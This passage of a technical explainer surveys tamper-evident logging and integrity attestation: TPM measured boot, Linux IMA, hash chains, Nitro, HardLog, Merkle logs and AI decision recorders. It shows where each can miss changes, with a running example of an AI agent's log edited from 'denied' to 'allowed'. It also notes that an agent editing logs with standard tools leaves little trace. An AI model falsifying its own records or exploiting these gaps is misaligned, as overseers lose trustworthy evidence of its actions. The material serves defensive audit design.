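Many cheap chips have no secure clock, so the researchers also designed a version that uses the verifier's challenges as time stamps. After a change to program memory, the circuit waits for the next genuine challenge and copies it into the reserved location. If the verifier keeps finding the same challenge there, program memory has not changed since it sent that challenge. A new value shows that the memory changed after the previous successful check, but not exactly when. The device must confirm that each challenge came from the verifier, because otherwise an intruder could resubmit an old one and restore the earlier value. The verifier must also never reuse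 a challenge.

The added circuits are small. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built both versions on an open-source copy of the MSP430, a 16-bit chip from Texas Instruments. The version with a clock increased the chip's logic and registers by 1.4% each, and the other increased them by 3.8% and 4.8%. These figures include the hardware for the older checking method. RATA can also save time, because a device whose program hasn't changed since the last check only needs to authenticate the reserved location. This made the check about ten times faster for 4 kilobytes of program memory.

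The design is for simple chips with a single processor core and about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. These chips have no page table, so an intruder can't use the redirection that defeats Vigilare. The design watches only program memory, so it doesn't detect changes to data. The researchers assume that an intruder may control all the software but can't alter the circuits or cause faults in them.

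The same principle could apply to a model in use, because its weights should not change after loading. No one has shown this on an AI accelerator, which has many cores and over a million times as much memory. The circuit would also fail to detect a bit flipped by Rowhammer, because there would be no write to the affected address and the recorded time would stay the same. The faster check covers only that time, so it would miss the flip, which a full hash of the weights would reveal.

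### Drives that keep the old version

None of these monitors keeps a copy of what the intruder overwrote. A storage device is better placed to keep one, and solid-state drives already do so briefly as a side effect. A drive has to erase a large block of flash memory cells before it can write to any of them again, so it can't replace data in place. When software overwrites part of a file, the drive writes the new data to empty cells, updates its internal map and marks the old cells as out of date. The old data stays there until the drive erases those cells to free up space, but an ordinary drive isn't guaranteed to keep it and has no normal command for getting it back.

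Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University turned the idea into a security feature well before solid-state drives were common. *Self-Securing Storage*, by Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, describes S4, a system in which the storage device records every request it receives and keeps every old version of the data for a set period. The host can't turn this off. A later report, *Intrusion Detection, Diagnosis, and Recovery with Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2002), explains that the protection depends on the narrow interface between host and device, which lets the host request reads and writes but not run its own software on the device.

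If the administrator in the earlier example had saved the log on such a device, the block containing "denied" would have survived. The request history would also have recorded when the new block arrived.

Keeping every version takes space and time. S4 adds new data at the end of a log instead of searching for the old location, and it records small changes to file information without copying all of it. *Design and Implementation of a Self-Securing Storage Device* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) reports performance comparable with conventional storage and estimates that disks of the time could hold several weeks of versions, especially if the device compressed them and stored only the differences.

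How long the history lasts depends on how much the host writes:

retention time = space for old versions / data written per day

With 2 terabytes of space and 100 gigabytes of writes per day, old versions last 20 days. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a training run that saves it every hour writes about 3.4 terabytes per day, and old versions would last only about 14 hours. An intruder can also shorten the period by writing large amounts of useless data. The device must then either drop old versions early or refuse new writes.

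RSSD, a solid-state drive design published in 2022, is meant to protect against ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment for the key. The drive keeps out-of-date data and a time-ordered list of operations, then sends both to a remote server over a network connection that the host's software doesn't control. How far back the history goes therefore depends mainly on the remote storage.

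### Telling a bad write from a good one

The history in S4 would show that someone changed "denied" to "allowed", but not whether the change was justified. It might not identify the person, because an intruder who controls the host can send requests to the device under another user's name.

With Copilot, an administrator has to read each report and decide whether a rootkit or a new driver caused the change, because both alter some of the same tables. In RATA, the verifier compares the recorded time with its own knowledge of when the last approved update took place. This works well for software that changes a few times a year. If the record changes every second, the latest write is always recent, so its time doesn't help the verifier tell whether the write was approved.

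Records that frequently change need a rule about which changes are acceptable. KI-Mon, a version of Vigilare, has a list of permitted values for some locations. For example, the kernel stores the address of the routine that reads each file, and the only valid routines are those belonging to the file's type of file system. KI-Mon ignores a write if the new address belongs to one of those routines and reports it otherwise.

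KI-Mon can also compare two records. Many rootkits load as kernel extensions and then delete themselves from the kernel's list of extensions. Adding and removing extensions are both normal, so neither write is suspicious by itself. KI-Mon waits 30 milliseconds after an extension loads and checks whether it is still on the list. If the extension is missing from the list but its code is still in memory, KI-Mon reports it as hidden.

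New log entries should go at the end, and old ones should stay as they are. A storage device can't enforce this just by protecting the blocks in use, because the last block is often partly full and the host has to rewrite it to add a line. The device needs to compare the two versions and accept the new one only if it begins with everything in the old one. The edit from "denied" to "allowed" fails this test. *Storage-based Intrusion Detection* (Pennington, Strunk and colleagues) includes tampering with audit logs among the intruder actions that a storage device can detect, even after the intruder has taken over the host. Write-once media and HardLog, a dedicated device for storing logs, go further and prevent changes to old entries.

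This rule still allows new false entries. It also needs exceptions for routine maintenance, such as deleting logs after a year, and an intruder could try to disguise a deletion as maintenance.

Weights are harder to monitor during training, because a training step can change almost all of them and no part should stay the same. Checking that values fall within a permitted range doesn't help much. Tung and colleagues found that very few of the wrong results caused by hardware faults are infinite or invalid, and a deliberate change could easily stay within the normal range. A rule that only the training program may write to the weights would exclude other programs, but not an intruder who had taken control of the training program.

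A stricter rule is that the new weights must follow from the old ones. In the simplest form of training,

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

so a second machine with the old weights and the same training data can repeat the step and compare the result. The two machines must do the calculations in the same order, as they did in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, or rounding alone will produce differences. Repeating every step doubles the computation. Repeating a random 1% of the steps adds only about 1%, but it leaves a 99% chance of missing a change that affects a single step. Neither catches poisoned training data, because both machines would use it. Once training ends, a much simpler rule is enough: nothing may write to the finished weights until someone approves a new version.

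## What does a TPM report say about a record that is changed later?

Vigilare and RATA are research prototypes, but many ordinary computers contain a commercial device, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), that keeps evidence about the software they run. The TPM is a separate chip or protected firmware that stores keys and hashes, and it can sign a report of those hashes for a remote party. It doesn't monitor memory or disks, and it has only the hashes that software sends it.

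### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware runs first and loads a boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system's kernel. In measured boot, each stage measures the next by taking a hash of its code at that moment. *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture*, by Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, describes how the running stage adds the hash to an event log and sends it to the TPM before starting the next stage. A malicious boot loader can't suppress the record of its own hash, because the firmware makes that record before the boot loader runs.

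Nothing measures the first piece of code to run, called the root of trust for measurement. Manufacturers usually make it unchangeable. If someone replaced it, the replacement could load a malicious boot loader and send the TPM the hash of an approved one.

The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

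new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Asokan and Paverd, in *Remote Attestation*, apply the rule to three components with measurements m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub> and m<sub>3</sub>. The register starts at zero:

R<sub>1</sub> = H(0 || m<sub>1</sub>)

R<sub>2</sub> = H(R<sub>1</sub> || m<sub>2</sub>)

R<sub>3</sub> = H(R<sub>2</sub> || m<sub>3</sub>)

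As a simplified example, suppose that H multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The measurements are 12 for the firmware, 20 for the approved boot loader and 48 for the kernel. An intruder has installed an altered boot loader with a measurement of 35.

| Component | Register with the approved boot loader | Register with the altered boot loader |
|---|---|---|
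| Firmware | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Boot loader | 3 × 12 + 20 = 56 | 3 × 12 + 35 = 71 |
| Kernel | 3 × 56 + 48 = 216, keep 16 | 3 × 71 + 48 = 261, keep 61 |

The event log is an ordinary file or area of memory, so once the system is running the intruder can change the 35 to 20. But anyone who replays the edited log through the same function gets 16, while the register holds 61. If the intruder doesn't change the log, the replay gives 61, which matches the register, but 35 is not the measurement of any approved boot loader.

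With the toy function, the intruder could still escape detection by extending the register with one more measurement, 33, which turns 61 into 16. Finding such a measurement is infeasible with a real hash function. These registers are designed to clear only on a restart, after which the firmware measures the altered boot loader again.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier may belong to the machine's owner, a customer or an auditor. As with RATA, it sends the machine a new random number each time, here called a nonce, and the TPM replies with

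report = Sign(K, nonce || register values)

where K is a private key that only the TPM can use. Engineers usually call this report a quote. The machine sends the event log along with it.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how the verifier checks this evidence. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent, since otherwise the machine could be returning an old report. It then replays the log and compares the result with the signed register values. If they match, it checks each hash in the log against a list of reference values, which normally comes from the manufacturer. The log needs no signature of its own because the signed register values commit to every entry.

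The verifier must also know which machine produced the report. Otherwise, an intruder could pass the request to an unmodified machine and return that machine's valid report. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore require the manufacturer to install certificates that tie the TPM's keys to the device's serial number.

Reference values are easy to supply for the startup sequence, which runs in the same order each time. Once the operating system is running, programs start in an unpredictable order, so the verifier needs an approved hash for every file that might appear. Asokan and Paverd consider such lists very hard to maintain because there are many software packages and they change often.

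### How secure boot differs

Secure boot also checks each stage before it runs, but it checks a digital signature and stops the machine if the signature is invalid. It produces no evidence for a remote party. Measured boot would record the altered boot loader's hash and then let the boot loader run. A computer can use both.

A valid signature may not be enough to show that software is safe. *Attestation Security*, the security documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, explains that an attacker can install an old boot loader with a known flaw. Secure boot accepts it because an authorized vendor once signed it, and vendors can't easily revoke the signing key without preventing many other machines from starting. The documentation recommends that the verifier compare the measured hash with a list of hashes for current boot loaders.

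### The gap between measurement and report

The altered boot loader was already in place when the firmware measured it. The registers reflect code and data as they were when software measured them, so they don't show a change made afterward. The measurement may have happened weeks before the TPM signs the report, and the nonce proves only that the signature is recent.

In 2008, Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues showed in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* that a program can be changed after the computer measures it. They wrote a small login program and let the computer load and measure it. Then, acting as an intruder who had exploited a flaw in the kernel, they changed one bit of the program in memory. This reversed the test in the password check, so the program accepted any wrong password.

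The TPM's registers didn't change, because no software had sent the TPM a new measurement. A report signed then would have described the original program. When the researchers removed their attack code, the original byte returned, so even a fresh hash of the program's memory would then have shown no change.

The same gap affects secrets. A TPM can hold a key that it will use only while the registers have approved values. Bratus and colleagues give the example of a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for other parties' public keys, which protects its signing key this way. If an intruder altered the authority's software in memory, the TPM would keep using the key for the altered software.

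### Making the TPM respond to writes

As a remedy, Bratus and colleagues proposed connecting the TPM to the circuit that translates memory addresses. A write to measured memory would trigger a trap, and a small routine would then extend a register. In one version they considered, the routine hashes the memory again after every change, so that the register reflects each change. In the other, it extends the register with a random value at the first change and can then stop monitoring.

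They chose the random value because it takes less time. It also reveals when a byte was changed and then restored, because nobody can reverse an extension. RATA gets a similar result on small chips by recording the time of the last write.

The researchers used the Xen hypervisor as a stand-in for new hardware and attacked a measured program in three ways. They wrote to its memory through another program's page table, redirected the measured program's own page table to different memory, and made its read-only pages writable. The prototype detected all three attacks. It could detect the redirection, which defeats Vigilare, because it monitored the page table entries as well as the memory itself.

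The prototype did not cover direct memory access by other devices. It also couldn't detect attacks that leave the program's code intact but use crafted input to make it behave harmfully. Like RATA, the method suits data that rarely changes. If it were used on a log, the first legitimate entry would trigger the random extension.

### Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture

Measured boot ends once the kernel is running. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) then measures programs and other files. When a program opens or runs a file that the policy covers, IMA hashes the contents, adds the hash and the file's name to a list in the kernel, and extends a TPM register, normally number 10. IMA can also work like secure boot and refuse access to a file whose hash doesn't match a stored value.

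The default policy covers all programs, other files that contain executable code, kernel extensions, device firmware and any file the administrator account opens for reading. The policy skips several special file systems, including one that keeps temporary files in memory, according to the Linux kernel's policy documentation (2008).

IMA works well for files that rarely change, because the verifier can look up their hashes. A log's hash changes with every entry, so nobody can publish an approved hash in advance. The kernel documentation includes example rules that exclude the system log and the audit log from measurement.

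An administrator could leave the logs in the policy, but the result would not be very informative. According to Zohar (2025), who maintains IMA, it adds a violation record to its list when one program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing. The record means that the file may change during or after the measurement. IMA adds another kind of violation record when a program opens a file for writing while another is reading it. Logging programs often keep their files open for writing all day, so viewing a log can produce a violation. Neither record shows which words changed or whether the change was legitimate.

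IMA also doesn't check data that is already in memory. It would have hashed the login program's file correctly and missed the altered byte. An AI server may load a model's weights once and use them for weeks. IMA records, at most, the hash of the weights file when the server opens it. Under the default policy, it doesn't record that hash if the program reading the weights runs under an ordinary user account.

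### A disk that returns different data the second time

Bohling and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit the gap without altering the kernel or the program in memory. They assumed the attacker controls a disk drive or its firmware, perhaps by tampering with it before delivery. The drive returns the correct file when IMA reads it to compute the hash, then returns an altered file on later reads.

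Linux often doesn't need to read a file from the drive again, because it keeps recently used files in memory. But if the file is too large, or other programs need the space, Linux discards parts of it from memory and rereads them from the drive when necessary. IMA doesn't hash the file again when this happens, because the kernel hasn't detected a change to it.

The researchers simulated such a drive for a virtual machine with 512 megabytes of memory, with IMA set to block files with the wrong hash. A one-megabyte program that checked itself immediately after loading was intact. With a 768-megabyte program, the drive replaced 201,202 of the 201,216 memory pages the researchers targeted, and IMA reported nothing.

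They also tested programs that fit in memory but waited two minutes before checking themselves. None of a 64-megabyte program changed when other software used 1 megabyte of memory during the wait, but about 64% of it changed when other software used 256 megabytes. Even the one-megabyte program was vulnerable when it ran a second time after Linux had cleared its copy from memory.

Bohling and colleagues acknowledge that IMA's designers never claimed it protects against malicious drives. They expect the problem mainly on small embedded computers, which have little memory. A large weights file could create similar conditions on a much bigger machine, but they did not test that case.

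Linux already has better-suited tools, including dm-verity and fs-verity, which arrange the hashes of small blocks in a Merkle tree and check each block whenever Linux reads it from the drive. IMA can record an fs-verity hash instead of its usual one. The block checks protect against a drive that returns altered data, but they suit only data that doesn't change, and they don't detect changes made in memory after the read.

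### What Keylime's verifier can conclude

Keylime collects TPM reports from many machines at regular intervals and checks their boot logs and IMA lists. When a log matches the signed register, the verifier can conclude that the log contains the entries the TPM received since startup, in the same order. The TPM does not ensure that those entries describe what happened, so the verifier relies on the firmware, the boot loader and, for IMA, the kernel to record events accurately.

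The TPM doesn't check which program sent an entry. Keylime's documentation warns that an attacker can add false entries to the end of the IMA list and that the verifier can't distinguish them from real ones. In the boot log, extra entries would stand out because they would come after the startup sequence ends. False entries can't remove genuine ones, so they don't help an attacker hide an unapproved program that IMA has already measured. The documentation also states that the IMA list can't guarantee a file's current state.

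Keylime's threat model assumes that an attacker fully controls the network and most of the machine, including its files and memory, but can't take over the components that produce the measurements. For IMA, those components include the Linux kernel. The model therefore doesn't cover an administrator who alters the running kernel, which administrators can do on many servers.

A rented virtual machine's TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs. According to Keylime, most such virtual TPMs no longer have a chain of trust that begins in hardware, so the customer is in effect relying on the provider's entire infrastructure. Confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts, can reduce this dependence, but some still rely on the provider's software.

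### Checking the kernel while it runs

If the kernel can change after startup, something has to measure it again. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, built a system that does this with widely available components. Their main example is a mail gateway that filters messages on their way from a restricted network to a more open one. It combines four layers:

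- At startup, the TPM records the boot loader, the kernel and the security policies.
- While the machine runs, SELinux, an access-control system in the kernel, limits which programs can use which files. IMA refuses to start altered copies of the important programs.
- A program called the attestation manager runs the measurements in a fixed order and collects the results.
- Small separate programs take the measurements. One of them, the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), inspects the running kernel's code and important data, much as Copilot does.

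The TPM signs the results with a key that works only if the registers show an approved startup. LKIM checks the kernel first because a corrupted kernel could feed false data to every program above it. An intruder would then have to corrupt the kernel again within seconds to interfere with the later measurements.

The assumed attacker can log in as administrator, replace files, start the machine with different software, and corrupt the running kernel and quickly repair it. They can't change the hardware or its firmware, or time a kernel corruption precisely enough to fall within an attestation. They also haven't designed their attack around the weaknesses of this particular system.

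Thomas and colleagues changed the measured startup components one at a time, and each time the TPM withheld the signing key. LKIM detected a malicious kernel extension, and another check found a replaced SELinux policy. The system also detected or blocked altered versions of the mail programs.

They also used software to search for every order of corruption and repair that could fool the verifier. The search found no successful attack when all the assumptions about the attacker held, but removing any one of the main assumptions made an attack possible.

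An attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM used 5.05. Running one every 15 seconds reduced the number of messages the gateway handled by 1.3%. The researchers used a software emulator in place of a physical TPM, so the timing could differ somewhat on real hardware.

### What repeated measurement can still miss

LKIM gets its information about the kernel from the kernel itself, so a rootkit written to target LKIM could give it false data. Thomas and colleagues also confirmed that a corrupted kernel can turn IMA off. An intruder could then replace LKIM with a program that always reports an acceptable result. The researchers recommend running LKIM in a separate virtual machine that can read the kernel's memory without relying on the kernel.

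An intruder who controlled the kernel for a moment could later have the TPM sign false measurements, even after repairing the kernel. In the current design, a file on the machine contains data that a program needs to request signatures from the TPM, and the intruder could copy that data while in control. To prevent this, Linux would need a standard way to identify to the TPM which program sent each command, so that the TPM could reject requests from all but the intended program.

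Neither improvement would reveal every past change, because an intruder can alter the kernel and restore it between two checks, as with Copilot. Thomas and colleagues consider it infeasible to establish that a machine has always been in an approved state.

The measurements cover programs, policies and configuration files. A verifier could not check an ordinary log in the same way, because the log has no fixed reference value, but access rules could protect it indirectly. An SELinux policy could let the logging program add lines to the log and stop all other programs from writing to it, even those the administrator runs. The verifier could then confirm that this policy was in force at startup and again at each attestation. This would be good evidence that nobody had made an ordinary edit to the log, provided that nobody had corrupted the kernel between those checks.

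### A valid report and an edited log

Suppose an AI server with measured boot and IMA, but without such a policy, starts at 8:00. At 9:00, its log records the denied request from the earlier example. At 14:00, the administrator opens the log in an approved text editor and changes "denied" to "allowed". At 15:00, an auditor asks for a TPM report.

The report passes every check. The signature is genuine and the nonce is new. The boot registers still hold the correct values from 8:00, and the IMA list contains the hash of the editor, which is an approved program. The list doesn't show what the administrator did with the editor. If somebody had already used the editor that morning, IMA would not have added a new entry at 14:00, because it doesn't hash an unchanged program again. An AI agent that edited the log with the server's standard tools would leave just as little evidence.

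The report still shows that the server started with approved firmware and an approved kernel, so the log didn't come from a system that someone had replaced before startup. If the administrator had used a special program to falsify the log, the program's hash would probably appear in the IMA list. But the report is consistent with both versions of the entry, and with a log from which someone had deleted the line.

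The TPM could protect the log more directly if the logging program extended a register with each new entry, as the firmware does for the boot log. The edit at 14:00 would then make the replay fail. The verifier would need every entry used to extend the register, so Fedorkow and colleagues suggest keeping rare, important events separate from routine ones. A restart would clear the register, so someone would have to obtain a signed report before each restart and keep it where the administrator couldn't replace it.

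## Can a log be built so that an altered or deleted entry shows?

A TPM register commits to a whole series of measurements but keeps only the latest result. A log file has room for every intermediate result, and engineers use that room to build a hash chain. The logging program stores a hash with each entry, which it computes from the entry and the previous hash:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || entry<sub>i</sub>)

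Each hash therefore depends on all the entries up to that point.

### A chain with four entries

Suppose an AI agent's log has four entries: the agent started, the server denied its request for a confidential file, the agent sent a message, and the agent stopped. We represent these entries by the numbers 14, 25, 31 and 42 and combine them with the toy function from the TPM example, which multiplies the old value by 3, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits. Someone then changes "denied" to "allowed", which changes the second entry's number from 25 to 52.

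| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent starts | 14 | 14 |
| Request denied, later "allowed" | 3 × 14 + 25 = 67 | 3 × 14 + 52 = 94 |
| Agent sends a message | 3 × 67 + 31 = 232, keep 32 | 3 × 94 + 31 = 313, keep 13 |
| Agent stops | 3 × 32 + 42 = 138, keep 38 | 3 × 13 + 42 = 81 |

If the editor changes only the entry, an auditor who recomputes its hash gets 94 but finds 67 in the file. If the editor also replaces the 67 with 94, the mismatch moves to the next entry, where the auditor gets 13 but the file still has 32.

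But computing a hash takes no secret key, so the editor can recompute the hashes and store 94, 13 and 81, which makes the log consistent again. Deleting the last entry is even easier. Without the fourth entry, the log ends at 32, and every remaining hash is already correct.

An anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash kept where the editor can't reach it, exposes both changes. Suppose a colleague in another department wrote down "four entries, last hash 38". The rewritten log ends in 81, and the shortened log has only three entries. But an anchor covers only the entries made before it, so if the logging program sends one out every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite a new entry.

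### Forward integrity: erasing old keys

Replacing the plain hash with a MAC helps only while the key stays secret. The logging program needs the key for every new entry, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets it as well. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to limit the damage. The program uses each key for a fixed period, then computes the next one,

K<sub>i+1</sub> = H(K<sub>i</sub>)

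and erases the old one. The auditor keeps a copy of K<sub>1</sub> on another machine and can compute every later key from it.

Suppose the key changes every hour and an intruder breaks in during the third hour. The intruder finds K<sub>3</sub> and can compute K<sub>4</sub> and all later keys from it, and so can forge any entry from the start of the third hour onward. To forge an entry from the second hour, the intruder would need K<sub>2</sub>, and getting it from K<sub>3</sub> would mean reversing the hash function. Bellare and Yee called this protection of earlier entries forward integrity.

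Deletions show too if the program closes each hour with an authenticated entry that gives the number of entries so far. The intruder can delete the second hour's entries but can't write a valid closing entry to replace the old one. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also encrypts the log, so an intruder can't read the earlier entries either.

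The protection depends on the program erasing the old keys. If it saved one to a drive that keeps old versions of data, the intruder might recover it. The method also protects only entries written before the intruder takes control. An administrator with full control of the machine from the start can copy K<sub>1</sub> on the first day and later forge any entry in the log.

### Nitro: a new key after every entry

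Linux's audit system records the requests that programs make to the kernel, including those an intruder makes while trying to gain administrator rights. It queues the entries before writing them to disk, so an intruder who gains those rights quickly enough can alter entries that are still in the queue.

Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, present Nitro, a program that runs inside the Linux kernel and authenticates each entry as soon as the event occurs. It combines the entry with a running tag,

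new tag = Sign(K<sub>i</sub>, entry<sub>i</sub>, old tag)

and immediately replaces the key. By the time an intruder gains control, the keys for the entries about the break-in no longer exist. The auditor, who shares the original secrets, repeats the calculation and compares the final tags.

Saving intermediate tags helps the auditor work out which entries are intact, but it can also help an intruder. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stored its tags in readable form beside the entries, so an intruder could delete the most recent entries and present the tag from just before them as the current one. Nitro encrypts its saved tags with a secret that it then overwrites.

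Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro with two known attack scenarios, 20 times each. It detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unmodified entries. They also measured how much log data each system lost when seven demanding programs produced entries faster than it could handle them:

| System | Log data lost |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system | 31% to 98% |
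| eAudit, a fast logger without tamper evidence | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | 0% to 2.2% |

These losses matter as much as the cryptography. An intruder who can overload QuickLog2 may not need to forge any entries, because most will be missing. Nitro avoids much of the problem by giving each processor core its own key and tag, so cores don't wait for one another, and by moving entries out of the kernel in larger batches. The researchers report that it performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary applications.

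Nitro can't stop an intruder from deleting the whole log. The auditor would know that something had happened, but not what. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to special hardware as a complement.

### Write-once media

The oldest hardware solution is write-once storage. Commercial write-once drives and memory cards do not overwrite or erase stored data, even if the operating system sends a command to do so.

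*HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) lists several drawbacks of write-once drives. Somebody has to replace the drive when it is full. To read the log remotely, an administrator has to go through the operating system, which could return a false log without changing the one on the drive. The drives are also slow, because manufacturers design them for archives. Saving one megabyte of log entries took 128 milliseconds on a write-once USB drive and 24 milliseconds on a write-once memory card, compared with about 4 milliseconds on an ordinary solid-state drive.

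Saving each entry separately would be slower still. On the fastest connection tested, large blocks moved 78 times as much data per second as small ones. Loggers therefore collect entries in memory and save them in batches, but an intruder can alter the entries before they are saved.

### HardLog's separate audit device

Ahmad and colleagues built a device, HardLog, that keeps this wait short. It consists of a small computer board and a solid-state drive, which together cost $120, and it connects to the host by USB. The host can send new entries, which the device adds to the end of the log, but the device has no command for changing an old entry. Deleting entries requires a command from the system administrator over an encrypted connection that ends inside the device, so the host can relay the command but can't forge it.

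HardLog treats 11 kinds of request to the kernel, such as starting a program or changing permissions, as critical because attackers usually need one of them to take control. The host doesn't carry out a critical request until the device has confirmed that it holds all the log entries so far. For 33 other kinds that occur more often, such as reading a file, the host proceeds without waiting and sends the entries shortly afterward.

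The longest delay for these other entries is

d = 2t + c

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and c is the time needed to interrupt other work. The factor of 2 covers an entry that arrives just after the host has started sending the previous batch. A one-megabyte buffer takes about 6 milliseconds to send, which gives 12 milliseconds plus c. The researchers tried to slow the device by having 12 threads generate entries as fast as possible, and in 1,000 runs the delay stayed below 15 milliseconds. With a ten-megabyte buffer, it reached 83 milliseconds.

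The researchers consider 15 milliseconds short enough because the attacks they examined took hundreds of milliseconds. A much faster attack that avoided all the critical requests could still erase the last few log entries it generated.

HardLog slowed eight common applications by 6.3% on average, compared with 9.5% for Linux's standard audit system, which doesn't protect its entries. Redis, a database that makes very frequent small requests, slowed much more, by 48% with HardLog and 64% with the standard system.

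An intruder might also try to fill the device. When space runs out, HardLog rejects new entries and keeps the old ones, and the host pauses any program whose actions need logging. This preserves the evidence but lets an attacker halt the machine.

Nitro needs no extra equipment, while HardLog keeps the entries available after a break-in. HardLog also avoids a kind of false alarm. If a machine crashes, a system like Nitro can lose recent entries or the current tag from memory, and an auditor may find it hard to tell this loss from tampering. The two papers used different machines and mostly different tests, so the systems' speeds aren't directly comparable.

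Ahmad and colleagues designed HardLog to protect logs from a remote intruder, not a dishonest administrator. In the earlier example, the administrator who changed "denied" to "allowed" couldn't edit the entry on the device, but could delete it if they held the device's management key. An organization worried about its own administrators would need to give that key to someone else.

### Merkle-tree logs and outside witnesses

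A hash chain is awkward for outsiders to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million, an auditor needs every later entry, or at least its hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of four log entries:

root<sub>4</sub> = H(H(a · b) · H(c · d))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, d and H(a · b). The auditor can then recompute the root from these. This is called an inclusion proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, and it doesn't reveal the contents of the other entries.

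A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the whole of a shorter one. If the operator adds two entries with hashes e and f, the new root is

root<sub>6</sub> = H(root<sub>4</sub> · H(e · f))

An auditor who kept root<sub>4</sub> needs only H(e · f) to check the new root. If the operator had changed the second entry in the meantime, the hash of the new tree's left half would no longer equal root<sub>4</sub>, and no value of H(e · f) that the operator could find would combine with root<sub>4</sub> to give the new root. Other log sizes need a few more hashes. Certificate Transparency, a public system for recording the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses proofs of this kind.

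The operator can still keep two versions of the log, one with "denied" for the auditor and one with "allowed" for everyone else. Each version has valid proofs, so people can detect this deception, called a fork, only if two of them who were shown different versions compare their roots.

An outside witness makes that comparison routine. The witness stores the latest root and accepts a new one only with a proof that it extends the old one. Auditors reject any root that the witness hasn't accepted. This also exposes an operator who restores last week's log, because last week's root covers fewer entries than the one the witness holds. But an operator who controls the witness can make it accept any root.

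### Signed receipts for AI decisions

Several developers applied these methods to AI systems in 2026. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) examines when a system can correctly report that a record exists. His prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks each request to an AI system against a written policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. If the prototype replied before saving the record, a crash could erase the evidence of a decision that had already taken effect. The receipt therefore includes a field that shows whether the storage system had confirmed the save.

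Waiting for that confirmation slows the prototype considerably. In tests on an Apple M4 Pro, a decision without any record took about 1 microsecond. A signed receipt for a record still waiting to reach the disk took 142 microseconds, and the prototype could issue about 27,000 per second. Waiting for confirmed storage raised the time to 16 milliseconds and cut the rate to about 240 per second. Adding more workers didn't increase the rate, because the prototype saves records one at a time to keep them in order.

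The prototype later groups the records into a Merkle tree and signs the root. Someone who kept a receipt can then demand the matching record and an inclusion proof. A valid result shows that the holder of the signing key recorded this decision under this version of the policy. It doesn't show that the AI model ran or that the system obeyed the decision. The person checking also has to trust the operator's software, keys and storage. Beshane explicitly excludes forks, the restoration of an older log, and an attacker who replaces the code, keys and logs together.

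Beshane acknowledges that the released prototype did not reproduce the performance figures published for an earlier version. He measured the new version himself, on one computer, so its figures also need independent confirmation.

### Agent Flight Recorder and its public anchor

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for disputes between organizations that don't trust each other's servers. It records what action an agent proposed, which safety rules the action was checked against, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records the documents the agent had used and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because the format varies between models.

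The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every batch of, say, 100. It then combines the new tree's root M<sub>t</sub> with the previous batch's result,

R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> || R<sub>t−1</sub>)

and publishes R<sub>t</sub> on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single operator can easily rewrite it. The entries themselves stay private.

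The researchers simulated four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With the public anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Forked log | 0% detected | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because this design stores each entry's hash only in the next one. The chain's other figures would also be lower against a more capable attacker who recomputed all the later hashes, as in the four-entry example, since the altered log would then pass the check on the chain alone. The simulated attacker evidently didn't try this.

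Protected logging took about 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for plain logging in the same test, so the protection added about 27. The paper's summary incorrectly gives the 48-microsecond total as the added time. Even the total is short compared with most actions an agent takes. Publishing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network linked to Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measurements from 100 test transactions with assumed prices.

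An auditor who finds a match knows that the entry hasn't changed since its batch was published. The auditor must trust that the blockchain stays available and that nobody had taken over the agent's computer before the recorder made the entry. Someone must also have kept the entry, because the blockchain holds only its fingerprint. At one action per second with batches of 100, the newest entries have no anchor on the blockchain for up to 100 seconds, and an operator could extend that time by delaying publication.

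### Halo-record

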